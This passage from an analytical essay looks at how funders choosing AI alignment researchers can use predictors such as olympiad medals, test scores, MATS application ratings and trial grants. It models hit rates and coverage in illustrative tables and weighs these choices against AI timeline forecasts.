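| Doctoral students | Early twenties | GRE subject test | Top tenth for citations | Validity of 0.24 | About 19% | About 19% | Citation data come from one 1966 report |
| Ordinary hiring | Any working age | Work-sample test | Top tenth for supervisors' ratings | Validity of 0.33 | About 23% | About 23% | Ratings barely separate the best |
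| MATS | Adult | Whole application | Mentors' ratings | 0.34 and 0.48 in two intakes | Unknown | Unknown | Only fellows have ratings |
| Long trials | Adult | Months of real work | Supervisors' ratings | 0.44 in ordinary jobs | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody followed the people turned down |

The hit rates and coverage for doctoral students and ordinary hiring are estimates that assume bell curves and a selector who picks the top tenth.

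A funder shouldn't rank these predictors by hit rate, because the criteria differ so much in difficulty. One worker in ten is in the top tenth by definition, whereas only one Caltech student in 862 wins a major prize. Even a small change of criterion can change the hit rate substantially. Of the 259 highest scorers in the Duke talent search, 7.5% had tenure as college professors by age 40, but only 4.3% had tenure at research-intensive universities (Medical Xpress, 2016).

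### The common pattern

Very high scorers in SMPY had a larger relative advantage in rarer outcomes, though fewer of them reached those outcomes. The top 1 in 10,000 earned doctorates at 1.8 times the rate of the top 1 in 100, and 53% of them had one. They got tenure at the top 25 universities at four times the rate, but only 6% of them had such a post. IMO gold medals likewise predicted Fields Medals much better than they predicted ordinary productivity.

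Multiples like these are easy to misread because they depend on the base rate. *The talented 1 in 10,000*, a blog post about SMPY, reports that 2% of Americans, 22% of the top 1 in 100 and 44% of the top 1 in 10,000 have doctorates. The most selective group earned doctorates at 22 times the general rate. Lubinski and colleagues had earlier reported that the same group was pursuing doctorates at over 50 times the expected rate. They must have used a base rate below 2%, since 50 times 2% is already 100%. A funder should ask for the hit rate itself before judging a multiple.

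Any marker rare enough to give a large multiple also misses most of the people who succeed, while broader markers miss fewer. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Philippe Aghion and others, which used IQ scores from an army entrance test. Being in the top tenth raised a person's chance of becoming an inventor by two to three percentage points, compared with an average of 1%. If 3–4% of the top tenth became inventors, they made up 30–40% of all inventors. That is a far larger share than any medal identifies, though most inventors never come close to winning a major prize.

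The broad markers are also more consistent with the findings of the 2025 review than its advice to selectors suggests. Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that many world-class adults outperformed most of their peers when young. These adults were often missing from the very top of the junior rankings, but few selectors would have placed them near the bottom.

### Where the cases differ

Mathematics medals predicted scientific prizes well and biology medals did not, so a funder can't assume that contest medals are equally predictive in every subject.

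The cases also differ in whether test scores or interests seem to matter more, and much of the difference comes from range restriction, since scores predict less in a group already selected on them. Among thirteen-year-olds, scores separated future professors from the rest even within the top 1%. Among doctoral students at leading departments, which had already selected students on their scores, GRE scores didn't distinguish the future leaders, but the men's interest in science did. A funder should look for qualities that earlier selectors haven't used, such as how well applicants choose problems.

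A measure can predict who gets chosen without predicting who performs well. MATS's coding scores predicted admission but not mentors' ratings, and economics departments' admissions rankings didn't predict students' first jobs. MATS recommends dropping the coding test for this reason. But it also recommends telling mentors which applicants have a referee from an AI safety organisation, mainly because such applicants are more likely to be chosen. This information barely improved its predictions of ratings, so the advice could repeat the mistake of using the coding test.

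What a marker predicts also depends on a person's opportunities. Agarwal and Gaule found that IMO contestants from low-income countries later received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich ones. Another study, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that medallists produced more after moving to the United States, and that lack of money kept many from studying where they wanted. A medallist from a poor country may be less likely to succeed without help than one from a rich country, but may have more to gain from a grant.

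### How many medallists a funder would have to back

If each person has a chance *p* of winning a major prize, the chance that none of *n* people wins is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 90% chance of including at least one winner, a funder needs this to be 10% or less:

n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Group | Chance of a prize | People needed for a 50% chance | People needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold medallists | 1 in 56 | 39 | 128 |
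| Caltech alumni | 1 in 862 | 598 | 1,984 |

Backing 56 gold medallists would give only a 64% chance of including at least one winner, because some groups of 56 will have two or three winners and others none. There are about 50 new gold medallists a year worldwide, so 128 medallists is roughly two and a half years' worth.

The calculation assumes that the medallists succeed independently and at the past rate. That rate probably comes from only about ten winners, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The funder would need 257 people if the rate were 1 in 112, and about 1,590 at Caltech's rate of about 1 in 690, which leaves out the youngest alumni.

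For a funder outside mathematics, the odds are much worse. IMO contestants won about 88 of the prizes that Agarwal and colleagues counted, but only 11 were outside mathematics. If gold medallists' prizes divide the same way, about 1 in 450 gold medallists wins a prize outside mathematics, and the funder would need about 1,030 of them. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for medallists who switch fields.

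### Twenty stars among 2,000 applicants

Most funders choose from applicants with varied records, not from a list of medallists. Suppose a programme about the size of MATS in summer 2026 has 2,000 applicants and 120 places, and that 20 of the applicants will become stars.

If scores follow a bell curve, the top 120 applicants score more than 1.55 standard deviations above the mean. The stars are the top 1% on the criterion and average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on it. With a validity of 0.5, their scores average half of that, 1.33, with a spread of about 0.87, so about 40% of them get a place.

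| Validity | Stars among the 120 | Hit rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 1.2 | 1.0% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 3.6% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 6.7% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 10.4 | 8.7% | 52% |

MATS concludes that applications explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. A good process with 120 places might therefore select eight of the 20 stars, nearly seven times as many as a lottery would. It would still reject the other 12 and give 112 places to people who don't become stars.

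The table relies on the favourable assumptions that the validity holds among all applicants, that everyone offered a grant accepts it, and that the grants don't change who becomes a star. Research output needn't follow a bell curve, because the calculation uses only people's rank. But the score has to predict as well at the very top as it does elsewhere. If ten of the 20 stars owe their success to luck unrelated to the score, a validity of 0.5 finds about 4.6 stars.

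The largest assumption is that the funder knows the criterion. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.5 for mentors' ratings, but the ratings correlate at only 0.5 with the research that matters. If the test predicts that research only through whatever the ratings measure, its validity for the research is 0.25, and the programme finds 3.6 stars. In alignment, nobody knows how strongly mentors' ratings correlate with the research that matters.

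### Screening, recruiting and combining markers

Rejecting weak applicants is easier than ranking strong ones. With a validity of 0.5, the programme could reject the lower-scoring 1,000 applicants and lose about 1.3 of the 20 stars. But if it had 20 places and gave them to the top scorers, it would pick only 2.6 stars. A weaker test needs a lower cut-off, because with a validity of 0.3, rejecting the lower-scoring 1,000 would lose four stars.

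Better recruiting can help as much as better testing. MATS warns against expecting dramatic gains from a new selection process because it thinks the applicant pool limits the quality of fellows more than the scoring does. In the example, doubling the pool with equally good applicants would raise the number of stars found from 8.0 to 10.7, about as much as raising the validity from 0.5 to 0.6 would. Three of the five analysts Open Philanthropy hired might not have applied without personal encouragement.

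A funder can also combine several mediocre markers, as long as they don't all measure the same thing. If *k* markers each have validity *v* and correlate with one another at *c*, the validity of their average is:

combined validity = v × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c))

| Markers, each with a validity of 0.3 | Combined validity | Stars among the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.30 | 4.3 |
| Two that correlate at 0.5 | 0.35 | 5.0 |
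| Two unrelated | 0.42 | 6.4 |
| Three unrelated | 0.52 | 8.4 |

An olympiad medal and a high score on a mathematics test probably overlap a lot, so the score adds little once a funder knows about the medal. MATS's research-taste scores and composite scores were almost unrelated, so combining them is more promising if both turn out to predict research ability.

### Small grants with renewal

A funder can also give many people a small grant and renew the grants of those who do best. Suppose the programme's test has a validity of 0.3 and its budget would pay for 120 full grants. It could instead make 60 full grants and spend the other half on small trial grants. Suppose also that the trial has a validity of 0.5, its errors are unrelated to the test's, and the programme chooses the final 60 on trial results alone.

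| Cost of one trial | People on trial | Stars on trial | Stars with a full grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | None | None | 4.3 |
| One-eighth of a grant | 480 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| A quarter of a grant | 240 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Half a grant | 120 | 4.3 | 3.8 |

With the cheapest trials, the programme supports about a quarter more stars while making half as many full grants. When a trial costs half as much as a grant, the programme does better by choosing once, without trials.

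The stipend for Neel Nanda's five-week trial is less than a tenth of what a full MATS fellowship can cost, so renewal after a trial makes sense there unless staff time is very expensive. Open Philanthropy's three-month trials cost about five months' pay per person, including severance. At that price, a trial has to be much more accurate than a test to be worth running.

Renewal also helps only if the funder is willing to stop funding some people, whereas MATS extends most of its fellowships. Letting rejected applicants reapply is a cheaper way to offer a second chance. MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly because more of them got through the early stages. It can't yet tell whether they had improved or whether more promising applicants were more likely to reapply.

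### When there may be only a few years

All these calculations assume that the funder can wait for results. The AI Futures Project's forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

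The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The median expert put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 at 80%. If it arrives, they expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. They defined it as an affordable AI that beats nine in ten professionals at most non-physical work. That is an easier standard to meet than beating top experts, so the two groups disagree by more than the gap between their dates.

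The longer forecast comes from a survey of experts, and experts have recently underestimated AI progress. The survey closed in May 2026, before METR's estimate. Its median respondent predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to do software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts had underestimated it and that superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting) had done even worse.

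The next table shows how old three people would be at the dates in these forecasts.

| Person in 2026 | Age in 2027 | Age in 2039 | Age in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 12 with a top SAT score | 13 | 25 | 36 |
| IMO gold medallist of 18 | 19 | 31 | 42 |
| Doctoral student of 25 | 26 | 38 | 49 |

On the short forecast, a talent search for children can't produce any alignment researchers in time. Childhood scores and medals matter only for people who are already adults. They are still useful there, because a gold medal from 2010 is easy to look up. But the 1 in 56 figure is the chance of winning a prize over a career, and the chance of doing important alignment work within a year or two of entering the field is unknown. The funder should give more weight to research the person has already done than to early scores or medals.

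Trials are also less attractive when forecasts leave little time. A 12-week fellowship starting in January 2027, with a 6- to 12-month extension, would end between about October 2027 and April 2028. If only a year remains, a three-month trial uses a quarter of it and leaves the funder little time to benefit from a better choice. When the funder can already read a candidate's research, a quick decision may be worth more than a slightly more accurate one.

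In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and argues that a plan has to work whether or not it does. A funder who agrees could put most of their money into adults who can start now and a smaller share into students and medallists. The students' grants would probably be wasted if such an AI arrives in 2027, but if it arrives later, an 18-year-old gold medallist could have more than a decade of research ahead.
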